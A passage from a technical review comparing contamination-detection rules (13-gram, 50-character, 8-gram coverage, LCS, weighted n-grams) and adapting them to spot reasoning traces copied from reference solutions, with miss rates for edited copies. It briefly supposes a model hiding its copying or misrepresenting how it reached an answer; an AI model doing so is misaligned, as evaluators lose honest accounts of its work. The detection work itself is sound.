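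The chance estimate used earlier gives a rough idea of how much longer matches should be. Masking numbers raises the chance that two random positions in the reference hold the same token from 1.5% to 5.2%, and masking variables as well raises it to 6.2%. For texts of 8,000 and 150 tokens, keeping the expected number of accidental matches below 0.05 requires a minimum n of 5 without masking, 6 with numbers masked and 7 with both masked. This is close to the Moss adjustment, though the estimate understates the overlap in routine algebra.

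### What current pipelines do

Normalisation rules vary widely across four recent projects, all of which look for benchmark problems in training data rather than copied solutions in reasoning traces. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared the data in *daVinci-Prover* for models that write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The data contains both Lean statements and problems in ordinary language, and they match each kind against benchmarks differently.

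| Project | Normalisation | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, Lean statements | Remove comments and proofs, normalise Unicode, hide the theorem's name | The same statement, with at least 20 tokens and 80 characters |
| Zhu and colleagues, ordinary language | Unicode and "math-aware" normalisation | The same complete problem, with at least 12 content tokens |
| Zou and colleagues, main check | NFKC, lower case, only letters, digits and underscores | A shared 13-gram or 14-gram |
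| Zou and colleagues, "math-aware" check | Keep LaTeX commands, numbers and operators | A shared 8-gram, used only to choose pairs for review |
| *MixtureVitae* | NFKC, lower case, tokenisation, no stop words | At least three different 13-grams, making up at least 0.1% of those in the document |
| Lorup | Ignore spacing and case when comparing whole problems | The same text; 13-grams for competition problems; word 8-grams or a shared opening in a final check |

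Zhu and colleagues have the strictest normalisation rules, which include hiding the theorem's name and removing proofs. They found 29 of their 2,137 evaluation problems in the training data, 16 of them from a single benchmark, and left approximate matches for people to review. Hiding the theorem's name is safe because it has no mathematical content. Removing proofs makes sense when looking for leaked questions, but a check for copied solutions would have to keep them, since the proof is the part that a model would copy.

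The "math-aware" check by Zou and colleagues illustrates the opposite risk. Their main check found no matches, while the 8-grams that keep mathematical symbols matched 405 pairs. Many of these matches may be ordinary formulas, because `x^{2}+1=` is already an 8-gram if braces and operators count as tokens. A language model reviewed 190 candidate pairs, chosen by several methods, and judged none of them contaminated. The review left out at least 215 of the 405 pairs, but it supports the decision not to treat such a match as proof.

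The two conditions in *MixtureVitae* matter at different document lengths. An 8,000-word trace has nearly 8,000 13-grams, and 0.1% of those is about eight, so three matches would not be enough to flag it, though they would be enough in a 1,000-word document. The project applies identical normalisation to the benchmarks and the training data, which all of these rules require.

Whole-text matching can miss overlap even when it ignores spacing and case. Lorup's final 8-gram and opening check found 35 more problems that overlapped with the training data in a set of evaluation problems that had already passed such a comparison. Many of the problems removed at this stage were near-duplicates of training problems.

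### A procedure for reasoning traces

No single set of rules works for every kind of copying, so it makes sense to calculate two scores. A light version removes differences in typing:

1. Rewrite superscripts and fraction characters, then apply NFKC and merge the different minus signs.
2. Delete delimiters and commands that affect only appearance.
3. Merge true synonyms, and convert LaTeX and plain-text symbols to Unicode.
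4. Replace `&` and `\\` with spaces outside matrices.
5. Remove thousands separators, put spaces around operators, strip punctuation at the ends of words and lowercase the prose.

An aggressive version then replaces numbers and variables with placeholders and merges `\cdot` with `\times`. It should use a slightly larger n. The table compares the two versions on the examples in this section and the original paraphrased copy.

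| Texts compared | Light, n = 8 | Aggressive, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and trace A | 100% | 100% |
| Reference and trace A with k renamed to j | 9% | 100% |
| Reference and trace A with new values | 0% | 100% |
| Reference and trace B, the paraphrased copy | 0% | 0% |
| The two unrelated equations | 0% | 100% |

A high light score means that the trace contains long stretches of the reference as its author wrote it. If only the aggressive score is high, the trace may be an edited copy or may just contain routine algebra. The last row shows that raising n to 10 does not distinguish these two cases. Reporting only the aggressive score would hide the difference between verbatim copying and either of them.

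The rules are worth testing before use. Lorup checked whether the scoring program would accept each problem's own reference answer. The program rejected 150 of 8,983, nearly all because the reference contained malformed LaTeX. A similar test for a copying check is to retype a few reference solutions in different notation and confirm that the light score is still 100%.

The normalisation code should be separate from the matching code. Moss has a different front end for each kind of document, and they all feed the same matching program. Schleimer and colleagues say this design was essential for supporting many formats. A dataset with both Lean proofs and ordinary solutions would need the same arrangement.

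Finally, the program should record the original position of each character in the normalised text. When one character becomes several, as ½ does, they all get the same position. The program can then highlight any match in the original trace and reference, which Schleimer and colleagues consider much more useful than a percentage. A reviewer who sees the original text will notice if the "35" in a match was 3.5 in one text and 35 in the other.

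## What do the 13-gram and 50-character rules say, and what does each miss?

Most thresholds in use today come from reports on language models, in which developers checked whether benchmark questions had leaked into the training data. People usually quote these rules as a single number, such as 13 words or 50 characters, and leave out the accompanying conditions. When a rule is applied to a reasoning trace, the reference text replaces the benchmark question and the trace replaces the training corpus.

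### GPT-3: one run of 13 words

OpenAI used 13-grams in two easily confused ways for its language model GPT-3. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes both.

One 13-gram rule filtered the training data. It split each document at spaces into lowercase words without punctuation, then looked for any 13 consecutive words that also occurred in a benchmark. It deleted each match and a 200-character window around it, which cut the document into pieces. It discarded pieces shorter than 200 characters and removed the whole document if there were more than 10 pieces. An earlier version removed a document after a single match, but this was too harsh on books, because one quoted line could remove the whole book. The filter ignored any 13-gram that matched more than 10 training documents, because most of these were common cultural phrases or legal boilerplate.

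The other was an analysis of how much the benchmarks overlapped with the training data. For each benchmark, OpenAI set the match length N to the 5th percentile of example length in words, within limits. The minimum was 8, except on a few synthetic tasks, because smaller values gave spurious matches. The maximum was 13 "for performance reasons", which presumably refers to the amount of computation. An example counted as "dirty" if it shared an N-gram with any training document.

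In this analysis, 13 was therefore a cap that kept the search's computation manageable. The GPT-3 paper gives no evidence that a 12-word match is coincidental. Later descriptions of the rule also vary. In their review of earlier work, Singh and colleagues say that GPT-3's rule needed only one match, which agrees with the GPT-3 paper, but the metric they base on it measures the share of tokens inside matches.

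Both versions miss copies with frequent small edits. If a model copies a 150-word solution but changes every thirteenth word, it makes 11 changes and leaves no shared run longer than 12 words.

### GPT-4: three random samples

For GPT-4, OpenAI switched from matching words to matching characters. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it removed everything except letters and digits from the benchmark and training text. It then picked three random 50-character substrings from each benchmark example and counted a match if any of them appeared in the training data. If an example had fewer than 50 characters, OpenAI searched for the whole example.

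Without spaces, 50 characters is about ten English words. Any copied run shorter than that is invisible to this rule, and a longer run escapes if none of the three samples falls inside it. Suppose the cleaned reference has R characters and the trace contains c consecutive characters of it. There are R − 49 places where a sample can start, and c − 49 of them put the whole sample inside the copied passage. The chance that at least one of three independent samples lands there is

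$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{c-49}{R-49}\right)^3$$

For a 600-character reference, there are 551 possible starting places.

| Consecutive characters copied, out of 600 | Samples that would match | Chance of catching the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 11 of 551 | 6% |
| 120 | 71 of 551 | 34% |
| 200 | 151 of 551 | 62% |
| 300 | 251 of 551 | 84% |
| 450 | 401 of 551 | 98% |

A model could therefore copy a fifth of the solution word for word and go undetected two times out of three. Detecting that copying 95% of the time would take 22 samples.

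The misses would also be correlated across traces for the same problem. OpenAI picked the samples once for each benchmark example. A check that did the same for each reference would use the same three samples on every trace, so if sixteen traces copied the same 120 characters, it would catch all sixteen or none.

Sampling saves time in a search of an enormous corpus, but for one pair of texts a program can check all 551 substrings almost instantly. Checking them all would still miss a copy in which every fiftieth character is different, a change of only twelve characters, or 2% of the text.

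The report says that small differences between texts cause false negatives and that false positives also occur. Its check used only the question or its context, not the answer. An audit of reasoning traces needs to compare each trace with the worked solution and leave out the question, because a model may quote the question without copying the solution.

### PaLM, Llama 2 and Infini-gram mini: how much of the text matches?

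A single match doesn't measure how much of a text was copied, so several later rules require a minimum share of the text to match. Google's rule for PaLM, its 2022 model, counts a benchmark example as contaminated if 70% of its 8-grams occur in the training data. Meta describes the rule this way in *Llama 2* (2023), and Singh and colleagues word it almost identically ("over 70%"). Applied to a trace, this rule is reference coverage at n = 8 with a threshold of 70%.

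That threshold is high enough to miss long copies. The rule would not flag a trace that copies 107 consecutive words of a 150-word solution, because those words contain only 100 of the solution's 143 8-grams, or 69.9%. A few edits can also hide a complete copy. Five well-separated word changes leave coverage at 72%, and a sixth lowers it to 66%, below the threshold.

*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) reads PaLM's rule in the opposite direction, counting a training document as contaminated if more than a set percentage of the n-grams in one of its sentences appear in the benchmark data. The paper describes this rule as so strict that very few documents meet it. The two readings can give opposite results for a trace that copies one sentence of a long solution, because reference coverage is low but every n-gram in the copied sentence matches.

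Meta's rule for Llama 2 compares tokeniser tokens without normalising the text. A token counts as contaminated if it belongs to a run of more than 10 tokens that also occurs in the training data. The two copies may differ in up to four positions, but not in the first 10 tokens or the last one. The score is the share of the example's tokens that are contaminated.

The familiar cut-offs of 20% and 80% come from this paper, but neither one decides whether an example was copied. They define four overlapping groups of examples:

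- "clean", below 20%
- "not clean", 20% or more
- "not dirty", below 80%
- "dirty", 80% or more

Meta then compared the model's scores on these groups and concluded that contamination had affected a benchmark only if all four groups differed clearly from what chance would produce. It repeated the analysis with minimum run lengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens to reduce matches assembled from fragments all over the corpus, so the "10-token rule" that people remember was only the lowest setting. For each affected benchmark, it reported the largest minimum that still showed an effect, which was 40 tokens for one and 50 for another.

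Llama 2's rule misses a copy in which every tenth token is changed, because a match must begin with 10 identical tokens. The four mismatches it allows after that can only be substitutions, not insertions.

*Infini-gram mini* combines GPT-4's 50-character substrings with Llama 2's cut-offs. It takes a substring starting at each word of a benchmark entry, rather than at every character, and scores the entry by the share of these substrings that occur in the corpus. Entries below 20% are "clean", those from 20% up to 80% are "suspicious", and those at 80% or above are "dirty".

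Because this rule keeps spaces, its substrings are about eight words long, so in ordinary prose the score should be close to reference coverage at n = 8. It is more sensitive to differences in typing, though, because the search is case-sensitive and doesn't normalise the text. In a complete copy of a 150-word solution, four well-separated one-character changes would lower the score to about 77%, changing the result from "dirty" to "suspicious".

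*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) loosened this check by using 10-token substrings and counting any passage with a similarity of at least 0.6 as a match. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 test items, and the looser search flagged 36 more.

### Qwen2 and Phi-4: two conditions at once

The rule for Alibaba's Qwen2 models is the only one of the seven based on the longest common subsequence, which allows gaps of any size. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, first remove all symbols and punctuation and split both texts into tokens. They remove a training sequence $s_t$ if some test sequence $s_e$ meets both of these conditions:

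$$|\mathrm{LCS}(s_t, s_e)| \geq 13 \quad\text{and}\quad |\mathrm{LCS}(s_t, s_e)| \geq 0.6 \times \min(|s_t|, |s_e|)$$

It is not entirely clear how the subsequence test fits with the n-gram matching that the Qwen2 team also used. They write that n-gram matching may have a high false negative rate because some expressions are common in mathematics and code, but common expressions cause false positives, so they probably meant that. They call the subsequence test "another constraint", which suggests that they removed a text only if both tests flagged it. Anyone who uses the subsequence test alone may therefore be applying a much looser rule than they did.

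*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan et al., 2024) describes Microsoft's hybrid method, which first checks for shared 13-grams. It marks a training text as contaminated if the text shares a 13-gram with a benchmark, unless that 13-gram is on a list of allowed phrases. The list was built from 13-grams that are common in Wikipedia and the training data. One entry is "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii", a standard set of multiple-choice options without its punctuation.

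If no 13-gram matches, the program counts shared 7-grams and divides by the number of 7-grams in the shorter text. A ratio above one threshold counts as "partial contamination" and a ratio above a higher one counts as contamination, but the report does not give either value, so nobody can reproduce this part of the rule exactly. When a trace is longer than the reference, the ratio is reference coverage at n = 7.

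In the report's worked example, the average weight of a crew of oarsmen rises by 1.8 kg when a new man replaces one who weighs 53 kg. In the training problem, the new man weighs 71 kg and the solver must find the number of oarsmen. In the benchmark problem, there are 10 oarsmen and the solver must find the new man's weight. The problems share a run of 21 words, so they have 15 of 38 7-grams (39%) in common. Each problem contains the other's answer, so the match deserves attention even though the questions differ. The shared run has "1 8" in place of 1.8, so one number counts as two words.

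The table sets out all seven rules. The last column lists copying that a rule cannot detect, however the program is implemented.

| Rule | Unit | Normalisation | Threshold | Misses by construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Words: 13-grams in the filter, 8 to 13 in the analysis | Lower case, no punctuation | One match; the filter ignores 13-grams found in more than 10 documents | Copies with no unbroken run of N words; in the filter, widely shared passages |
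| GPT-4 | Three random 50-character substrings | No spaces or symbols | One match | Runs under 50 characters, and longer runs that no sample falls inside |
| PaLM | 8-grams | Lower case, no punctuation, according to Singh and colleagues | 70% of the 8-grams | Partial copies, and full copies with scattered edits |
| Llama 2 | Tokeniser pieces in runs of more than 10, with up to four mismatches | None | Below 20% is clean, 80% or more is dirty | Copies with an edit in every 10 tokens |
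| Qwen2 | Longest common subsequence, in tokens | No symbols or punctuation | 13 tokens and 60% of the shorter text | Short copied passages, and many copies with the steps reordered |
| Phi-4 | 13-grams, then 7-grams | Apparently lower case, no punctuation | One 13-gram that is not on the allowed list, or a 7-gram ratio above an unpublished value | Copies with no unbroken run of 7 words |
| *Infini-gram mini* | 50-character substrings, one from each word | None, case-sensitive | Below 20% is clean, 80% or more is dirty | Copies with a change in every 50 characters |

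### What the rules make of traces A, B and C

None of the seven rules flags Trace B, the paraphrased copy in the counting problem. Its longest run in common with the reference is two words, and its longest common subsequence is five tokens after symbols are removed (3, 1000, 997, 142 and 143). None of the rules flags Trace C, the independent solution, either, so they don't distinguish it from the copy, and neither did the longest common substring.

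The results for Trace A, the near-perfect copy, depend on notation. In the next table, the first column of results compares the texts as typed, with only the clean-up that each rule prescribes. The other two columns apply the light normalisation from the previous section first. Those columns keep mathematical symbols, except in the GPT-4 and Qwen2 rows, because those rules delete them. The Llama 2 row assumes a tokeniser that splits numbers into digits.

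| Rule | A as typed | A after light normalisation | A with k renamed to j |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Missed | Caught | Caught at N = 8, missed from N = 9 up |
| GPT-4 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| PaLM | Missed (0%) | Caught (100%) | Missed (9%) |
| Llama 2 | Clean (at most 16%) | Dirty (100%) | In between (about 75%) |
| Qwen2 | Caught (100%) | Caught (100%) | Caught (83%) |
| Phi-4 | Probably missed (about 5% of 7-grams) | Caught | Depends on the thresholds (17%) |
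| *Infini-gram mini* | Clean (0%) | Dirty (100%) | Clean (0%) |

Trace A repeats every word of the reference, but six of the seven rules fail to detect the copying in the texts as typed. Deleting punctuation does not help, because the longest shared run is then only seven words (29 characters without spaces), as the previous section showed.

Llama 2's mismatch budget helps detect the renamed copy. After the second renamed variable, ten tokens match exactly ("≥ 0 Since n ≤ 1 0 0 0 we"), the minimum needed to start a run. The run continues past two more renamed variables to the end of the solution. It covers 31 of the 40 tokens, or 29 excluding the mismatched tokens.

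Qwen2's rule catches trace A in every form, but that doesn't show it is the best of the seven. Trace A is as short as the reference, and the same rule would flag almost anything in a long trace.

### A corpus is much larger than a trace

These rules search for matches in enormous collections. Llama 2's training data had 2 trillion tokens and Qwen2's had 7 trillion. An audit compares one reference with one trace of perhaps 8,000 tokens. Under the earlier estimate, the expected number of accidental matches is proportional to the amount of text searched and shrinks by a factor of p with each extra token of n. The difference in n that makes a corpus of $10^{12}$ tokens and a single trace equally prone to accidents is

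$$\Delta n = \frac{\log(10^{12}/8000)}{\log(1/p)}$$

With p = 0.1, the difference is about eight tokens, so a 5-word match between one trace and one reference is about as surprising as a 13-word match somewhere in the corpus. Eight is a rough figure, because the difference is about four tokens if p is 0.015 and 15 if p is 0.3.

The calculation suggests that a 13-word minimum is stricter than a single comparison needs, and that n = 8 gives up less protection against chance matches than it seems to. It doesn't justify subtracting eight from 13 and using 5-grams as proof of copying, because it ignores stock phrases, which are just as long whether the search covers one trace or a trillion tokens. OpenAI set a minimum of 8 words for most tasks for a similar reason.

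The advantage also shrinks when an audit covers many pairs. Across 285,500 pairs of this size, the number in Tang and colleagues' dataset, a rule that flags any single match loses between five and six of the eight tokens. A rule that requires a large share of the reference to match is much less affected, because one chance match is not enough to trigger it.

### Other reasons to change the rules

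Developers could also tolerate more false alarms than an auditor can. *Llama 2* describes the 13-gram approach as "deliberately conservative", because it was meant to produce a clean set of test examples. Wrongly discarding some examples makes the benchmark a little smaller, but wrongly flagging a reasoning trace may lead somebody to conclude that the model cheated.

Quoted problem statements can also cause false alarms. GPT-3's rule marked 94% of the examples in DROP, a benchmark that asks questions about a supplied passage, as dirty because the passages came from the web. Every matching training document contained only the passage, without any of the questions or answers. A trace that restates the problem will trigger the same false alarm if the reference restates it too. A shared 20-word sentence would be enough to trigger GPT-3's and Phi-4's rules, but not PaLM's, because it accounts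 for only 13 of the 143 8-grams in a 150-word solution.

Phi-4's list of allowed phrases could include the problem statement's 13-grams, but the published algorithm applies the list only to the 13-gram test. The program would therefore have to exclude the problem's 7-grams separately.

Qwen2's rule needs the most adaptation, because a long trace can contain most of a short reference as a subsequence by chance. With a 150-word reference, the 60% condition requires 90 matching words. By the earlier estimate, that would take about 900 tokens of unrelated text when p = 0.1 and about 6,000 when p = 0.015. The 13-token minimum doesn't help, because the 60% condition already requires a much longer match. The rule could therefore flag most of a dataset in which no model had copied anything, unless the program compares the reference with short windows of the trace.

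The character rules can produce false positives when the reference is short. GPT-4's rule searches for the whole text when it has fewer than 50 characters, so if the reference is just the answer "143", the rule would flag every trace that reaches the right answer. *Infini-gram mini* reports a similar false positive, in which the question "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched an unrelated list of everyday sentences.

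## Have these thresholds been tested, and what do current pipelines use?

Developers mostly chose these thresholds by judgement. Two later studies tested thresholds systematically. One measured whether flagged benchmark questions raise a model's score, and the other had people label the matches. In both, strict string matching missed many real cases. Neither study looked at reasoning traces, so their numbers are only a rough guide for a copying check.

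### Judging a rule by its effect on scores

Singh and colleagues had no list of questions known to have leaked into the training data, so they used the model's benchmark scores to judge each metric. A model should do better on questions it saw in training. They define the estimated performance gain (EPG) as the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the questions the metric leaves unflagged.

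Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a metric flags 200 questions, of which the model gets 160 right. The model therefore gets 440 of the other 800 right, or 55%, compared with 60% overall, so the estimated gain is 5 percentage points.

Each metric gives every question a score from 0 to 1, and a threshold decides which questions count as contaminated. If the threshold is too high, leaked questions stay in the clean group and hide the gain. If it is too low, the flagged group fills up with questions that share only a stock phrase with the training data. To choose between thresholds, the study calculates

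$$z = \frac{\text{EPG}}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}}$$

where N is the number of unflagged questions and σ is the standard deviation of the model's results on the whole benchmark. In the example, σ is 0.49 and z is 2.9. A threshold that flagged 500 questions for the same 5-point gain would have a z of only 2.3, so the method prefers the threshold that flags fewer.

Picking the threshold with the highest z gives each metric many chances to show an effect by luck. But the formula also overstates the standard error, which lowers z, because the clean questions are part of the whole benchmark and the two scores tend to move together. If a metric flagged 200 questions at random in the example, the standard error of the gain would be about 0.8 points, while the formula uses 1.7.

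### The longest match found the most

The study covers 13 benchmarks and seven Llama 1 and Pythia models with 1.4 billion to 65 billion parameters, giving 91 model-benchmark pairs. The table shows the results at each metric's best settings.

| Metric | Score for a benchmark question | Pairs with a significant gain | Average z in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram match | Share of its n-grams found in the training data | 37 | 6.8 |
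| Token match | Share of its tokens inside a matching n-gram | 36 | 6.9 |
| Token extend | Share of its tokens inside matches, which may include mismatches | 33 | 7.7 |
| Longest match | Share of its tokens inside the single longest match | 54 | 6.3 |

The average z in the last column is misleading. It is lowest for the longest match because that metric also detected weak effects that the others missed.

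The best settings allowed no mismatches, and neither token extend nor longest match normalises the text, so the two metrics differ only in whether they pool all the matches or keep the longest. Keeping the longest raised the count from 33 to 54.

Much of the difference came from reasoning tasks. The longest match was the only metric that showed a significant gain on GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks). It did so in 11 pairs, all with Llama models. Word problems contain many of the template phrases that inflate pooled scores.

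Pooling did better on HellaSwag, where a model chooses between possible endings of a passage. The evaluation compares the probabilities the model assigns to each ending, so even scattered fragments of the right one may help. In a copying check, the longest match could similarly understate copying if a model borrows many short pieces of a solution, which is a reason to report coverage as well.

A match often had no measurable effect. On two common-sense benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, the metrics found matches for up to about half of the questions, but no model gained significantly. The largest Llama model, however, gained an estimated 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

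### The best thresholds were low

The threshold with the highest z ranged from about 0.05 to 0.40, depending on the benchmark. For the longest match, it was 0.10 to 0.12 on GSM8K and 0.18 to 0.22 on MATH. PaLM's 70% rule and Llama 2's 80% cut-off for "dirty" examples are far higher, but they pool matches, so they are not directly comparable.

For a 150-token solution, the GSM8K and MATH thresholds correspond to an unbroken match of 15 to 33 tokens. The best threshold varied much more between benchmarks (standard deviation 0.1) than between models on the same benchmark (0.02), so a threshold tuned on one set of problems may be wrong for another.

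One GSM8K question shows how little text can exceed such a threshold. It asks how many wheels are left over after someone assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The longest match in the training data was "cars and 73 motorcycles", preceded by 84 instead of 57, and the question scored 0.115. This four-word match must contain at least eight tokens, the metric's minimum, presumably because the tokeniser splits the number and the longer words. The two larger Llama models answered correctly and the two smaller ones did not. Singh and colleagues think a false positive is unlikely here, but one question isn't enough to confirm that.

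### Match length, mismatches and repeats

The study tried n-grams of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. On almost every benchmark, matching with n-grams longer than 8 tokens failed to flag some questions on which the models did better. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, 67.9% of questions had a match at n = 8 but only 33.8% at n = 10, and the models scored higher on the additional questions matched at n = 8.

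The study tested no value below 8, so 8 may not be the best choice. It also counts tokeniser tokens, so an eight-word rule is closer to its 10-token setting, which already missed cases. This supports calculating coverage at n = 5 words alongside n = 8, as suggested earlier for traces.

Raising the mismatch budget from 0 to 5 increased the scores but barely changed the order of the questions, with rank correlations between 0.978 and 0.997. The study chose a new threshold for each budget, so the higher scores did no harm. With a fixed threshold, a larger budget would flag more text.

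The researchers also tried ignoring n-grams that occurred fewer than 5, 10, 20 or 100 times in the training data, which contained more than a trillion tokens. Excluding these rare matches also missed questions on which the models did better.

### Limits of this yardstick

The study used base versions of Llama 1 and Pythia, both from 2023, without the later training that produces a chatbot or reasoning model. The evidence is also correlational, so a metric that happened to flag easy questions would show a large apparent gain even if no question had leaked. If a metric flags nearly the whole benchmark, too few clean questions remain for comparison.

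For reasoning traces, the bigger problem is that Singh and colleagues treat a match as a false positive if it doesn't raise the score. This makes sense for interpreting benchmark results, but a model may copy a solution to a problem it could have solved alone. Its accuracy would not change, but the trace would still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

### Testing rules against human labels

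Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, compared eight removal rules on 16 collections of mathematics problems used to train reasoning models, with human judgement as the standard. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs, each with one training problem and one benchmark problem, without seeing the rules' results. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a third review settled the rest.

Five of the rules used embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are. The table gives results for 146 pairs not used to choose a threshold.

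| Rule | Flagged pairs that were real | Real pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or nearly exact text | 100% | 7% |
| The same, or 13-gram coverage of at least 50%, or estimated Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7 | 70% | 30% |
| Either of those, or cosine similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| Either of those, or cosine similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| Either of those, or cosine similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
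| Exact matches, plus a language model's verdict on less certain pairs | 98% | 98% |

String matching missed most of the real pairs, and lowering the similarity cut-off found them only by also flagging many false ones. In a separate sample, the 0.80 rule removed 59 training problems, and reviewers judged 52 of those removals to be mistakes. Many collections reuse one template with different numbers, and embedding similarity barely separates these variants from copies. String matching has the same problem when numbers are replaced with placeholders.

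The recall figures, including the 98% in the last row, are probably too high because they count only pairs that the initial search had found. The string-matching rule was also unstable. Of the pairs it flagged here, 70% were real, compared with only 18% of those it flagged among the other 448 labelled pairs.

The rule that uses a language model works partly because its initial search is loose. That search keeps any pair with 13-gram coverage of at least 20%, 8-gram coverage of at least 30%, Jaccard similarity of at least 0.4, or cosine similarity of at least 0.80. None of these thresholds would justify removing a problem, but they are adequate for choosing which pairs to examine.

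### Settings in current pipelines

Recent reports show that model developers are also moving from a single fixed rule towards a search followed by a check. *Olmo 3* uses decon, the search tool described earlier. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, uses the same tool with different settings. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a training recipe from Amazon, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) comes from NVIDIA.

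| Pipeline | Search | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | 5-token n-grams by default, extended until 11 fail to match | Score that gives rare n-grams more weight |
| *K2-Horizon* | The same tool, with 8-token n-grams for questions | Score of at least 0.85 |
| Chang and colleagues, main screen | About 20 evenly spaced 8-word phrases per benchmark item | At least half the phrases match; people inspect unusually high counts |
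| Chang and colleagues, extra screens for maths and knowledge | Every 8-word phrase, and an embedding search | People review the pairs from the embedding search |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Word 8-grams and 13-grams, and an embedding search | A language model rates the severity at 3 or more out of 4 |

### Giving rare n-grams more weight

The score in *Olmo 3* is coverage with a weight $w(x)$ for each n-gram. In the notation used earlier, with the reference R in place of the benchmark item, it is

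$$O = \frac{\sum_{x \in G_n(R) \cap G_n(T)} w(x)}{\sum_{y \in G_n(R)} w(y)}$$

If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary reference coverage. The tool weights each n-gram x by its inverse document frequency, usually $\log(D/d_x)$, where D is the number of documents and $d_x$ is the number that contain x. With base-10 logarithms and a collection of 10,000 solutions, a stock phrase found in 1,000 solutions has a weight of 1, and an n-gram found in only one has a weight of 4.

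Suppose a 150-word solution has 143 8-grams, of which 20 are as common as that stock phrase and 123 are unique. A trace that matches only the 20 common ones and a trace that matches only 20 unique ones both have an unweighted coverage of 14%, but their weighted coverages are 4% and 16% respectively. Weighting therefore reduces the effect of stock phrases without a list of phrases to exclude. But the weights depend on the collection, and a phrase that is rare in published solutions may be common in reasoning traces.

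The tool combines separate scores for the question and the answer, with default weights of 75% and 25%. It searches for the question first and then for the answer nearby, so it could miss a trace that copied a whole solution without restating the question. To catch such copying, users could put the worked solution in the question's place.

Short texts are meant to need closer matches than long ones, but the formula printed in *Olmo 3* has the opposite effect. It leaves the scores of texts up to 20 tokens unchanged and reduces those of texts of 50 tokens or more by 20%. The 20% reduction was probably meant to apply to the threshold instead, so that only short texts would have to match perfectly.

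*K2-Horizon* uses 8-token n-grams, which make the search less tolerant of edits than 5-token n-grams do, because one changed token can break up to eight n-grams instead of five. If the limit of 11 failures applies to the running total, as the description suggests, a match can include two isolated changes at n = 5 but only one at n = 8.

The higher n and the 0.85 cut-off favour near-exact copies, and those are mostly what the pipeline found. It removed 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches, about 172,000 of which scored at least 0.95. Most leaked questions may be verbatim, or the search may just find little else. The report acknowledges that the search will not find paraphrased or translated questions. If the developers kept the default weights, even a document with a complete question but no answer would score only 0.75 and stay in the training data.

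### How much does string matching miss?

Chang and colleagues ran two extra searches for mathematics and knowledge benchmarks, which they considered most prone to leaks. A search for every 8-word phrase found 26 contaminated pairs. An embedding search followed by manual review found 42 more, so the phrase search had found only 38% of the 68 known cases.

Most of the 68 were verbatim or lightly reformatted problems from the 2024 AIME. At least a few of the 42 that the phrase search missed must therefore have been close copies, which suggests that differences in notation prevented matches. The main screen is described as only lowercasing the text, so better normalisation might have found some of these copies without embeddings.

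The main screen would miss many partial copies if someone applied it to traces. At least ten of its 20 phrases must match, so if they are spread evenly over a 150-word solution, a single copied passage has to be about 75 words long for the screen to flag it.

NVIDIA's developers tested their pipeline on benchmark questions altered in 13 ways, from adding spaces to translation, mostly at four strengths. Verbatim overlap of at least 50% recovered 26.3% of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. An embedding search with a cut-off of 0.85 recovered 61.2%, and a language model judge recovered 87.5%. None of the three flagged any of the 731 unrelated questions in this test.

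Recall for string matching was therefore 26% in NVIDIA's test, 30% in Xin's and 38% in Amazon's data. These figures are similar partly by chance, because each depends on which cases the researchers looked for or created. NVIDIA's would be higher if its test had included fewer translations, for example. All three also concern benchmark questions in training data. A model with a solution in its prompt may copy it more literally than a web page repeats an exam question, or it may have instructions to hide the copying. The figures therefore don't give the miss rate for traces, but they make it hard to treat a low overlap score as evidence that a model didn't copy.

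NVIDIA's full pipeline checks only the prompt in each training example. Without changes, it would miss a copied solution in the model's response unless the question also matched.

### Why the matches need checking

A loose search produces many false positives. The main Amazon screen flagged 11,874 training examples for one software benchmark because they shared standard test code with a single task. The developers inspected these examples and kept them. They removed 3,529 examples across all ten benchmarks in that screen.

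In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on another family of open models, the developers accepted the matches as they were and removed 60,367 of the 346,751 examples (17.41%) in one multilingual dataset. The report says that most of these were false positives. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes Arabic language models, uses decon after merging Arabic spelling variants and reviews the matches before removing anything.

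Reading the matches also shows why texts overlap, which a count alone does not. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a project on a Brazilian Portuguese model, the developers read all 73 benchmark items that overlapped with their training data and classified 26 as standard legal wording, 23 as past exam questions republished on websites, 5 as well-known cultural or literary text, and 19 as real overlap between datasets.

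Fixed rules are still in use. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a small model trained on one GPU, rejects an example if it shares a 13-gram with a benchmark and the longest common subsequence ratio is at least 0.60. This rule resembles Qwen2's with both tests required, and it removed 23 examples. A fixed rule takes little work to apply, but false alarms matter more for traces than for training data, so extra checking makes more sense for traces.

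A check for copied solutions could use the same two stages, with a loose overlap score to select traces and a person or language model to compare each one with its reference. The second stage can only reject candidates, so the first has to be loose enough to include edited copies. The review is also harder than in decontamination, where the reviewer only has to decide whether two problems are the same. Even a close match between a trace and its reference doesn't establish that the model had seen the reference.

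## How can copying be told from innocent resemblance?

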